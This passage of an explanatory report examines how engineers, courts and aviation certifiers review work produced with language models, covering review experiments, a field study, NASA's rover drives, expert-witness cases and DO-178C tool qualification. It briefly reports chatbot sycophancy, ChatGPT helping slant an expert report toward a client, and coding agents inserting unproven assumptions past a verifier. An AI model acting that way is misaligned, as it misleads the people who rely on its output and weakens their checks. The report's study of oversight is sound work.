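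Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy. When an explanation omitted part of what the postcondition required, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. More experienced programmers did no better.

The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models would probably write fewer bad ones. A program verifier would also catch many of these errors, because the functions were correct and could not satisfy a postcondition that specified a wrong result. But it would miss a mistake that appeared in both the code and the postcondition, and the reader would have to catch it.

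### Where reviewers look

An engineer may also ask a model to review the code first and start from its comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared this with ordinary review. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Some reviewers had no prior review to work from, and some started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. Others received a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written that review themselves but presented it as automatic.

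Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than reviewers working alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. Reviewers given a complete list of issues saved no time either, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Reviewers given either list concentrated on the places it mentioned. This gives some support to Siddique's theory that a model's list of hazards narrows an engineer's own search, although the experiment used code. A current model would presumably find more of the serious problems than GPT-4 did. But the narrowing also occurred with the complete list, so a better model may not prevent it.

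Labelling code as generated seems to affect how long people look at it more than how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as a model's work. Participants looked at the labelled code longer, up to 60% longer for a complex passage. Their eyes moved in steps of the same size whether or not the code was labelled, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading, although many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

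*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research from other fields in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Forensic examiners use the same principle in blind checking. An engineer could apply it by working out the expected test results from the requirement before opening the generated code.

### Twice as many changes at one company

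Unlike experiments, which last an hour or two, field studies can show how engineers review code over years and under deadlines. The most detailed is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which follows 802 developers at a customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product.

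The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this increase was due to AI. The researchers' preferred estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone at the company, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

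Other data suggest that this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review.

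Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise at He and colleagues' company. It even fell slightly.

### Why reversions miss defects

Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. Less careful review can make the first of these steps less likely. Here is an example with invented numbers:

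| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a fault | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Faults that someone notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reverted | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |

The share of faulty changes has doubled, but developers still revert changes at the same rate because they now notice a fifth of the faults, down from two-fifths.

By April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company by an estimated 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues seem right to interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and to acknowledge that they can't rule out a slower one.

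A more direct method traces each bug fix back to the change that introduced the fault. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this method and found a significant difference between agents' and people's changes in only one of the quarters it compared. The method still counts only faults that somebody found and fixed.

These results may not carry over to safety-critical work. Customers use support software all day and complain when it breaks, and its developers can usually undo a change quickly. A fault in spoiler software might appear only in a rare combination of conditions, and correcting it means repeating part of the verification. A flat reversion rate would therefore be even less reassuring there. The doubling in output may not carry over either. DO-178C requires independent checking at the higher levels, so an aircraft supplier couldn't let a third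 of the changes through without human review, and the generated code would have to wait for reviewers.

### A pilot at a car-parts supplier

*Generation and Verification* describes a trial in which nine developers at AUMOVIO used a coding assistant for two weeks on active production projects. The assistant had three tools, which generated code, edited it, and checked it against rules based on automotive standards. In most coding agents, the model determines when to run such checks. The researchers also let developers start a check themselves on any code, arguing that a model is badly placed to judge whether code it wrote needs scrutiny.

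Generated C functions scored better on these rules than the engineers' production code, but the checkers give higher scores to code that repeats safety checks. The researchers did not test whether the functions compiled or met their requirements.

The developers were less impressed than one might expect from the C scores. Only one said the generated code always conformed to the rules, while five said it did most of the time, two sometimes and one never. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely.

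The paper calls verification the most-used tool, but it received only four votes, against three each for generating and editing. More interestingly, developers also ran the verification tool on code they had written themselves, which suggests it could be useful even where a company doesn't allow generated code.

All nine developers were volunteers, and the results come from a survey at the end of the trial. The researchers did not log how often anyone used each tool, whether generated code went into the product, or how much the developers changed it first. The pilot therefore shows that some automotive engineers will run a check when it is easy to start, but it does not show that they found more faults. A clean result could encourage automation bias if developers assume it covers behaviour that the rules don't address.

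### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's model Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. A mistake could have ended the mission, though it could not have hurt anyone. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time if it heads toward a hazard.

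Claude used images and slope data from orbit to choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover, and wrote the commands for the drive. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

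People reviewed the Mars rover route that Claude planned, although NASA's announcement describes it as planned without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow passage more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more finely.

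The reviewers therefore had information that the model lacked, as well as a simulator that the mission already used every day. Participants in the programming experiments had neither. The rover could also steer around obstacles between waypoints on its own. But two successful drives are weak evidence about the failure rate, which could be as high as 78% by the same calculation that gives the 3/*n* rule. The drives also tested the whole process, including the engineers' corrections, so they don't show how the rover would have fared on Claude's original route.

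### Errors nobody noticed

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults in the code themselves, so they know that 43 silent ones remained. Neither the software company nor AUMOVIO has a comparable list of faults in its own products. A company could plant known faults in real changes just before review and, before release, remove any that reviewers missed. This would measure how often reviewers catch faults of those kinds, but not of kinds that nobody thought to plant.

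It is also hard to tell from field studies what would have happened without the model. He et al. compared developers' work with their own earlier work, but the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a human planner could have plotted the same two drives without seeing Claude's route, to provide a comparison.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in a working company. Some reviewers saw AI-generated patches that responded to their comments, and others did not. Reviews took 5.5% longer with the patches because reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. The team then hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and the delay disappeared. This is an improvement for most software companies, but a supplier of brake software would first want to know whether reviewers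 had been finding faults in the extra time.

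## Court cases on expert reports prepared with language models

In a lawsuit, the opposing side's lawyers have a strong reason to look for faults in an expert's report, and they can question the expert under oath. In 2026, this scrutiny revealed how some experts had used language models. The case closest to safety engineering is *Laake v. 3M*, in which an engineer gave an opinion on the servicing of a gas-detection system.

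### The explosion at Watson Grinding

In January 2020, propylene gas leaked and exploded at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a factory in Houston. The blast killed three people, injured 18 and damaged roughly 200 homes, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Federal safety investigators found that the gas had come from a worn, badly crimped rubber hose, and that somebody had left a manual shutoff valve open. The factory had an automated system to detect gas, sound an alarm, start the exhaust fans and shut off the supply, but it wasn't working.

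The plaintiffs alleged that the manufacturer 3M had failed to service the gas-detection system properly. A few weeks before the trial, 3M hired an engineer to give an opinion on what competent service technicians should have done (the standard of care) and whether 3M's technicians had done it. He had never served as an expert witness in court. His 30-page report cost $90,000.

On the day before his deposition (questioning under oath before a trial), the plaintiffs' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes what they found there, a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed sources for the draft report and pointed to the use of ChatGPT. One of the lawyers, Will Moye, mentioned using Claude when he described the quick scan that turned it up. During the deposition the engineer handed over about 350 pages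 of his ChatGPT history, although the court had not ordered him to. (The lawyers' figure in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* is 300 pages of prompts.)

In one prompt, the engineer asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". In another, he asked for help with "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M", according to court documents quoted in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026). He also asked for help undermining a witness for the other side.

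ChatGPT's draft stated that 3M was 0% responsible. According to Mondaq, the final report omitted that sentence because ChatGPT's review of the draft had described it as an "easy target" for a lawyer. Deleting the sentence made the report look more neutral but did not change the analysis, which the request had shaped.

### What each side said about the report

The engineer first testified that AI had not written his report, then moments later that it had helped with "formatting and everything else". The plaintiffs called him as a witness at trial, where he said ChatGPT had helped him draft "a straw man to build off of". He saw nothing wrong with this because he already had an opinion.

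His lawyer told CBS News that he reviewed thousands of pages of material before using ChatGPT for formatting, structuring and drafting, and that he did not delegate his opinions to it. 3M described him as an independent witness who reached his own conclusions and used AI as a tool.

Nobody disputes that ChatGPT helped to draft the report, but how much it wrote is less certain. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the share at more than 80% in one account and at 90% in another. Mondaq reports that the engineer agreed to 85–90% at the trial, while the other accounts attribute the estimates to the lawyers alone. None of the accounts explains how anyone measured the share. It is also a poor measure of harm, because a model could write 90% of a report without changing the expert's conclusions, or change them with one sentence.

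The jury awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, which disagrees with the verdict and intends to appeal. Adam Lewis, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, believes the engineer's testimony about his prompts affected the outcome. That is plausible, but the jury also heard other evidence about the safety checks. The verdict does not show which of the report's engineering statements, if any, were false.

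### A request that contains its own answer

Maura Grossman, who studies AI in law at the University of Waterloo, told CBS News that chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they try to please the user. If so, a report generated from a request like the engineer's is weak evidence even when all its sources are genuine.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model asked to clear a company of blame produces a convincing report 99 times in 100 if the company did its job, and 97 times in 100 if it did not. A reader who began with even odds should now think it 50.5% likely that the company did its job (99 ÷ 196), so the report is almost no help in deciding. Now suppose a model asked a neutral question produces a favourable report 80 times in 100 if the company did its job, and 20 times in 100 if it did not. After reading a favourable report, the same reader should move from 50% to 80%.

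The engineer says he formed his opinion first and used ChatGPT only to put it into words. If so, the report is as reliable as the analysis he did beforehand. The plaintiffs' lawyers say he also asked ChatGPT what specific machines were and how they worked. An expert might ask this to help explain a machine to a jury, so the questions don't prove that he lacked an opinion. Dated notes from before the first prompt would have been much better evidence of whether he already had one.

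Experts slanted their reports long before chatbots, because one side chooses and pays them. A language model makes a slanted draft quicker to produce, but using one also leaves a written record of what the expert asked for. To check whether the request slanted the draft, an expert could give the model the same documents with a neutral question, then ask for the strongest case against the client. Any finding that appears only when the request favours the client needs support from another source. This check would not catch all slant, because cues in the documents or earlier messages about what the user wants may also affect the output.

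### A report generated from an expert's notes

*Cornwall Council v M and F* [2026] EWFC 306, which the Family Court in Truro heard in September 2026, concerned the care of three children. The expert was an independent social worker who assessed parents and relatives. As far as the published accounts show, she did not ask the AI for a particular conclusion. The case did not involve engineering, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), describes it as apparently the first English decision to examine an expert's use of AI in detail, and expects the approach to apply more widely.

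Her first report did not mention AI. She later explained that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, but said that it had done no analysis and that she had checked all the content. Two later reports then turned out to contain Copilot's comments on its drafts. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) quotes one comment that recommended a version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised the wording for keeping "the tone balanced and analytical".

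The social worker told the court that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but that the opinions in it were hers. Judge Flexman accepted that the source material was the social worker's own. But the analysis, the subheadings and the way the report developed its points had all come from Copilot, and the report's language differed markedly from the way she spoke in court. The judge also considered that the leftover comments showed that nobody had adequately supervised the contents.

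The judge described a sliding scale of AI use. He considered transcribing conversations and correcting spelling and grammar in a closed system low-risk, and saw no significant problem with either. He considered generating an entire report from notes riskier, and this use reduced the weight he could give the document. He acknowledged that it is not always easy to tell help with presentation from authorship by AI.

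For this scale he drew on guidance that the Academy of Experts, a professional body, published in January 2026. The guidance classes generating substantive content as high-risk and suggests that experts tell their instructing solicitors before doing it. It classes summarising information as low-risk, but that rating seems too low for forensic work. In the phone reports that Das and colleagues checked, many claims went beyond the evidence. A summary also determines which facts the expert sees, so an omission can change the expert's opinion.

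The court could not place significant weight on the social worker's evidence, but AI was only one reason. The judge also found that her written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. The reports had other problems, and it was unclear whether these came from Copilot or from her notes. A forensic unit that kept the notes, the prompts and each draft could trace such errors to their source.

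### Finding an undisclosed author

Text that the engineer and the social worker had overlooked revealed their use of language models, and a more careful expert might leave no such clue. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple cited the additional em dashes in an expert's corrected report as evidence that she had used AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that the court called this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive".

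Watermarks may work better. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect. Google says it marks text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark theirs. Checking for a watermark gives a probability that a particular model produced the text. The check cannot show whether the expert held the opinion before the model wrote it, and it would miss text from an unmarked model.

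Having the expert disclose any AI use would be simpler. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, proposed a declaration on AI use, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026).

### Opinions that nobody can question

In the Canadian case *Shirran v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 4004* (2026), the owners of a flat in British Columbia blamed vegetable plants on the deck below for spiders and other bugs near their office window. As evidence, they gave the tribunal several AI-generated opinions that involved no human expert. The building's managers had consulted a retired entomologist, who said the plants were not part of the problem.

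The tribunal dismissed the claim and gave the AI opinions no weight because expert evidence "must come from a known individual with known qualifications", so it did not need to find a mistake in them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains such a rule by pointing out that courts already accept results from technical systems, but only when a human expert understands the output, takes responsibility for it and answers questions about it.

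A qualified expert may still be unable to explain a tool's output. *Abbott v Ministry of Defence* [2026] EWHC 941 (KB) dealt with two test cases on hearing loss from military noise. *Causation and quantum in MOD hearing loss claims* (Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that they belonged to a group of 10,440 claims. The judge gave no weight to the expert evidence that relied on an AI-based tool, because it was impossible to understand how the tool had obtained its results or to examine its workings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the judgment did not analyse the point further, and they do not identify the tool as a language model.

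In an American case that more clearly involved a language model, an expert in managing other people's money used Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Mosby's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* describes how the expert could not recall his prompts, name the sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it had reached its results. The court therefore could not test the cross-check, whereas a spreadsheet would have done the same job and shown every step.

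If courts strictly required that a tool's internal workings be open to inspection, they would rule out every large language model, since nobody can yet follow a model's calculations the way an accountant follows a spreadsheet. Forensic validation is a partial alternative because it can measure how often a method errs without explaining each answer. But the method has to be fixed, and an expert who can't recall the prompt can't specify which method to validate.

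### Whether experts must hand over their prompts

The engineer in *Laake* produced his chat history without a court order. *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* concerns whether an American federal court can compel an expert to hand over chat history. The foundation, an environmental group, is suing the operators of a petroleum storage terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, under water pollution and waste laws. One of its experts is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard.

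Her team used GPT-4 models, through Microsoft's Azure service, to search documents that the defendants had handed over and reduce them to a smaller set for her report. The defendants wanted the prompts, the outputs and related material. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) stresses that the dispute was limited to this use of AI.

On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected the Foundation's argument that an expert's prompts fall outside Rule 26, the federal rule on what the parties must disclose to each other. He held that an expert's method is "fair ground for discovery" and that choosing which documents to work with was part of the method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first federal decision of its kind. The decision was a short docket entry with no separate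 written opinion.

The order has not taken effect. The Foundation objected, and on 3 June the district court suspended the order while considering the objection, according to the legal technology association ACEDS. Shell opposed any delay, arguing that AI is "not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today (2026) reported. Scarinci Hollenbeck still described the order as suspended on 2 December.

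The magistrate judge's reasoning is persuasive for searches, because a search can shape an opinion before the expert reads a single page. Suppose a company hands over 50,000 documents, of which 200 record warnings about leaks and 200 record repairs. A prompt that asks for signs of neglect returns 180 of the warnings and 20 of the repairs. An expert who reads only those 200 documents sees nine warnings for every repair, although the full set contains equal numbers. Every document the expert cites would be genuine, and only the prompt would reveal the imbalance. (The example is invented, and Oreskes's team may have searched quite differently.)

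The case for disclosure is weaker when an expert uses a model only to polish sentences. Federal rules usually protect an expert's drafts, and a request to shorten a paragraph looks more like drafting than method. In *Laake*, however, the same request asked for a draft and set its conclusion, so a court that protected all drafting prompts would have protected that request too.

Prompts alone may also not be enough to reconstruct a search, since a model's answers can vary and a vendor may withdraw the model. The opposing party would need the outputs, the model's version and the documents the model searched. English forensic units must already keep similar records, so the American ruling would require little new record-keeping from them.

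### Which failures are easy to catch

The cases involve different failures, and checking a report's references would expose only invented content. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court in Minnesota rejected an expert's report in January 2025 because it contained AI-generated citations to nonexistent works.

| Failure | Case | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | *Kohls v. Ellison* | Looking up each source |
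| A conclusion steered by the request | *Laake v. 3M* | The prompts, or a rerun with a neutral question |
| Hidden authorship | *Cornwall Council v M and F* | Leftover text, drafts, or questions to the expert |
| Reasoning that nobody can examine | *Abbott v Ministry of Defence* | Asking how the tool reached its result |

An opponent can look up a citation in minutes and prove that the source does not exist. To find a steered conclusion, the opponent needs access to the expert's private files or a good deal of luck. Published cases will therefore contain far more invented sources than steered conclusions, regardless of which is more common in practice.

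### Over 2,000 cases and no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known collection of cases. His database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model had invented, usually fake citations. A report like the one in *Laake* would probably not qualify unless it also contained invented material.

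Very few of the entries concern experts. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only about 20, or 1.3%, involved neither, including judges and prosecutors as well as experts. The database is therefore mostly a record of false legal citations, and engineers and forensic examiners should be careful about applying it to their own reports.

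It also cannot show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many court documents were written with AI. The number of faulty ones is uncertain too, and Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains why: many fabrications go unnoticed, courts don't mention many of the ones that are noticed, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

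Very different rates of invented sources can lead to the same number of published decisions. Suppose experts file 10,000 reports written with language models. There will be 100 such decisions if 2% of the reports contain an invented source and half of those lead to a published decision, or if 40% contain one and 1 in 40 of those does.

The growth of the database is also hard to interpret. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. The rise could come from more frequent errors, wider use of AI, more careful judges or more people sending cases to Charlotin. If the share of AI-assisted documents with errors halved while the number of such documents grew tenfold, there would still be five times as many faulty documents.

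Counts also vary by source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797. One could in principle use the overlap between such lists to estimate how many cases they all missed, as Bloomfield did for missing defeaters. But all three draw on published court decisions, so even a good estimate would leave out errors that nobody caught.

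The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of cases in the United Kingdom, including suspected and disputed ones. It reached 100 entries in October 2026. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries and lawyers or their firms for 18%, but Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or file more documents that nobody else has read.

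To measure an error rate, researchers would have to choose expert reports at random, including unchallenged ones, and check every source and factual claim. They could tell whether an expert had steered the model toward a conclusion only if the expert had kept the prompts and agreed to hand them over.

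## How aviation certification treats generated code

Aviation authorities assess software before it is used on passenger flights, whereas courts examine an expert's report after the event, often only because an opponent objects. The authorities already have rules for tools that write or check software, in DO-178C and a companion standard, DO-330. RTCA issued both in December 2011, before today's language models existed, but the rules apply to any software tool.

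### When a tool needs qualification

Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it does its job properly. A developer has to do this if nobody verifies the tool's output and the tool removes, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires. The qualification applies only "within the context of a specific airborne system", so a supplier can't qualify a tool once and have that cover every aircraft.

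*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, uses two examples to show when a tool needs qualification. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, typically need no qualification because tests of the finished software verify their output. A generator that turns diagrams into level A source code needs qualification if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams.

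DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that they could insert an error. A code generator is one.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate a check and could miss an error, if the developer also uses the result to justify cutting some other activity. For example, a program verifier might show that a number never overflows, and the developer might then leave out the code that handles an overflow.
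- Criterion 3 covers other tools that could miss an error, such as one that measures test coverage.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The FAA and EASA publish the same levels in their guidance on tools qualified under the previous edition of the standard:

| Tool criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
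|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and the developer cuts another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool must meet 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5. A model that wrote the spoiler function would need TQL-1 qualification if nobody verified its code. In a separate paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that tools used to build a TQL-1 tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the software used to train it.

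A model that only reviewed code might fall under criterion 3, where qualification looks much easier because the required level, TQL-5, doesn't call for records of how the tool was developed. But the developer would still have to state which errors the model detects and show that it detects them. If the developer claimed that the model finds all code that disagrees with its requirement, no practical number of tests could demonstrate it.

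### A code generator and a language model

Conventional code generators do pass qualification. EEJournal describes one from the electronics company Thales that turns a structured data file into source code for level B avionics software, and that Thales qualified at TQL-2. A language model differs from such a tool in four ways that matter here:

| | Qualified code generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
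| Fixed behaviour | The same input always produces the same code | The same request can produce different code, even at temperature zero |
| Stated requirements | A document specifies what code each kind of input should produce | No document specifies the right code for every possible request |
| Version control | The developer keeps one version for the whole project | A vendor can change or withdraw a model that it hosts |
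| Known faults | The supplier can list faults and the inputs that trigger them | Tests give failure rates but seldom predict which requests will fail |

Conventional generators have faults too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites numbered fault reports for Copilot, which generates C code for monitoring other software and is unrelated to the Microsoft and GitHub products. According to one report, delaying a stream of arrays produces code that the compiler Clang rejects. An engineer who has read the report can avoid such streams until someone fixes the generator, but learning that a language model's encoder failed in two runs out of three doesn't tell the engineer what to avoid.

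A company could remove some of these differences by running its own copy of a model with settings that make the output repeatable. The lack of requirements is harder to fix. Once testers have confirmed that a generator handles the "and" symbol as specified, developers can rely on that wherever the symbol appears. A model's correct answer to one request in English is much weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly.

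### Generated code as unqualified output

A developer can avoid qualifying the model by verifying everything it produces. Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* that this verification may combine reviews, analyses and checks by other tools, as long as together they satisfy every objective that applies to the output.

EASA (2026) applied the same logic to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not a regulation, and "may not" allows for exceptions.

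On this route, the model's unpredictability matters much less, because all the evidence concerns the saved code.

The developer gets no certification credit for using a language model and must still complete every check that DO-178C requires for code written by a person.

### The spoiler function from requirement to approval

The developer first gives the authority a plan that explains how the project will meet its objectives, including any tool qualification. After that, a model could help at almost every stage:

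| Stage | What a model might do | What has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Suggest ways the spoilers could cause an accident | Safety engineers, who also search without the model's list |
| High-level requirements | Draft "the spoilers shall stay down in flight" | A reviewer other than the author, who compares the draft with the system's requirements |
| Low-level requirements | Spell out how the three conditions combine | An independent reviewer, who compares them with the high-level requirements |
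| Source code | Write the function | An independent reviewer, who compares it with the low-level requirements and traces each part to one; static analysis for the coding rules |
| Machine code | Nothing, because a compiler produces it | Tests on the processor that the aircraft will use; at level A, also a check for machine code that doesn't trace to the source |
| Tests | Draft test cases and expected results | An independent reviewer, who works out the results from the requirements and not from the code |
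| Coverage | Suggest why the tests never ran some part of the code | A coverage tool, which needs qualification if nobody verifies its measurements; an engineer, who decides whether a test or requirement is missing or the code is surplus |
| Final summary | Draft the account of what the project did | Quality assurance staff, who compare it with the records |

The authority then decides whether to approve the software. The applicant remains responsible for the evidence, whichever tools it used.

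Developers are already trying language models at the requirements stages. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a system that generates high-level and low-level requirements using fine-tuned language models, which have been given extra training for the task.

Mistakes made early in this process are harder to catch. If the model misplaces the brackets in the code, a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the code with the low-level requirement. If the mistake is in the low-level requirement, the code will pass its low-level tests. The mistake will then be caught only if someone notices the conflict with the high-level requirement or a test of that requirement exposes it.

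If a high-level requirement is wrong, every later check may still pass. The project then depends on the review against the system's requirements and on the safety assessment to catch the error. Requirements written with a language model therefore need especially careful review at that stage, even though they are in ordinary English and look easier to check than code.

### Using the same model for code, tests and review

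DO-178C also accepts a tool as the independent verifier if its check is equivalent to a person's. Two engineers could appear independent if one asked a model for the code and the other asked the same model for the tests. But the model could misread the requirement in the same way both times, and experiments have found that programs from the same model often fail on the same inputs.

Using the same model to write the code, write the tests and review the code can let many more errors through, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model misreads 10 of 1,000 requirements when it writes the code. If one engineer writes the tests and another reviews the code, and each has a 5% chance of repeating any given misreading, an average of 0.025 errors would survive both checks (10 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the same model does both and has a 50% chance of repeating each misreading at each step, the average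 would be 2.5 errors (10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 100 times as many.

Using the same model to write the function, write the tests and review the results also weakens the case for leaving the model unqualified. The Forum for Aeronautical Software exempts a code-writing tool from qualification only if someone verifies its output "independently of the tool". If people merely accept the model's conclusions, nobody has done that, and on a strict reading the developer would have to qualify the model at TQL-1.

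A different model would probably share fewer mistakes, but it would still be an unqualified tool. Engineers may use its comments to help find faults, as long as a person or a qualified tool performs the verification that counts towards approval.

### Where a proof can earn credit

A program verifier is a better candidate for an independent check, because its method doesn't depend on how the model wrote the code. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use mathematical proof for some of the verification. For the spoiler function, a proof that the source code complies with its low-level requirements could replace the review that normally checks this, along with some of the tests of those requirements. Tests on the real processor remain necessary because the proof doesn't cover the hardware.

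Developers who use DO-333 have to justify that their formal method is sound and that its assumptions are reasonable. If proof replaces tests, they can no longer rely on test coverage to reveal gaps, so they must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and the code does nothing unintended. A weak postcondition, such as one that only requires the spoiler angle to stay in range, would be a poor basis for showing this. The FAA also says that developers can't use the supplement on its own, and that their plan should identify which objectives the supplement adds or changes.

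*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows how proof and testing can be combined on automatically generated code. The software was for a drone, and its developers worked to the level B objectives. They measured structural coverage with an LDRA tool and used formal verification to support two source code objectives, verifiability and accuracy.

The verifier usually needs qualification because developers rely on its results. TQL-5 is enough if the verifier only automates its own check. At levels A and B, it would need TQL-4 if the developer also used the proof to justify cutting another activity. Even with a qualified verifier, a reviewer would still have to check the input for statements that the verifier accepts without proof, such as those Philipp's coding agents inserted.

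EASA's guidance says that formal methods may improve the detection of run-time errors, such as overflows. But for levels A and B, it recommends considering run-time protection in the software, because static analysis alone may not be enough. For the spoilers, this protection could be a separate check that rejects any angle outside the permitted range.

### Disagreement over the route

AdaCore, which sells programming and verification tools, is relying on qualified checkers. Its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, describes the company's GNAT Foundry product as combining AI-written code with SPARK proofs and full requirements tracing. AdaCore promises to prove "every line," but a proof that a line never causes an overflow does not show that the spoilers rise after landing. The product's value therefore depends on what its users specify.

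In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examine possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They classify each use by how autonomously the model works, how much impact it has, and how observable its output is. A model that completes a line of code while an engineer watches would rank low on autonomy and high on observability. An agent that rewrites requirements overnight would need much stronger safeguards. They find that models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without such safeguards. They also warn against rejecting the tools without good reason or relying on them too much.

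Another objection is that Graydon and Lehman's doubts about savings on safety arguments may also apply to level A code. In an invented example, a function takes 1,000 hours of work, including 150 to write the code and 600 to verify it. If a model cuts the writing to 30 hours, the project saves 120 hours, or 12%. A 20% increase in verification time would cancel that saving. Such an increase is plausible if reviewers have to trace and understand code that nobody on the team wrote.

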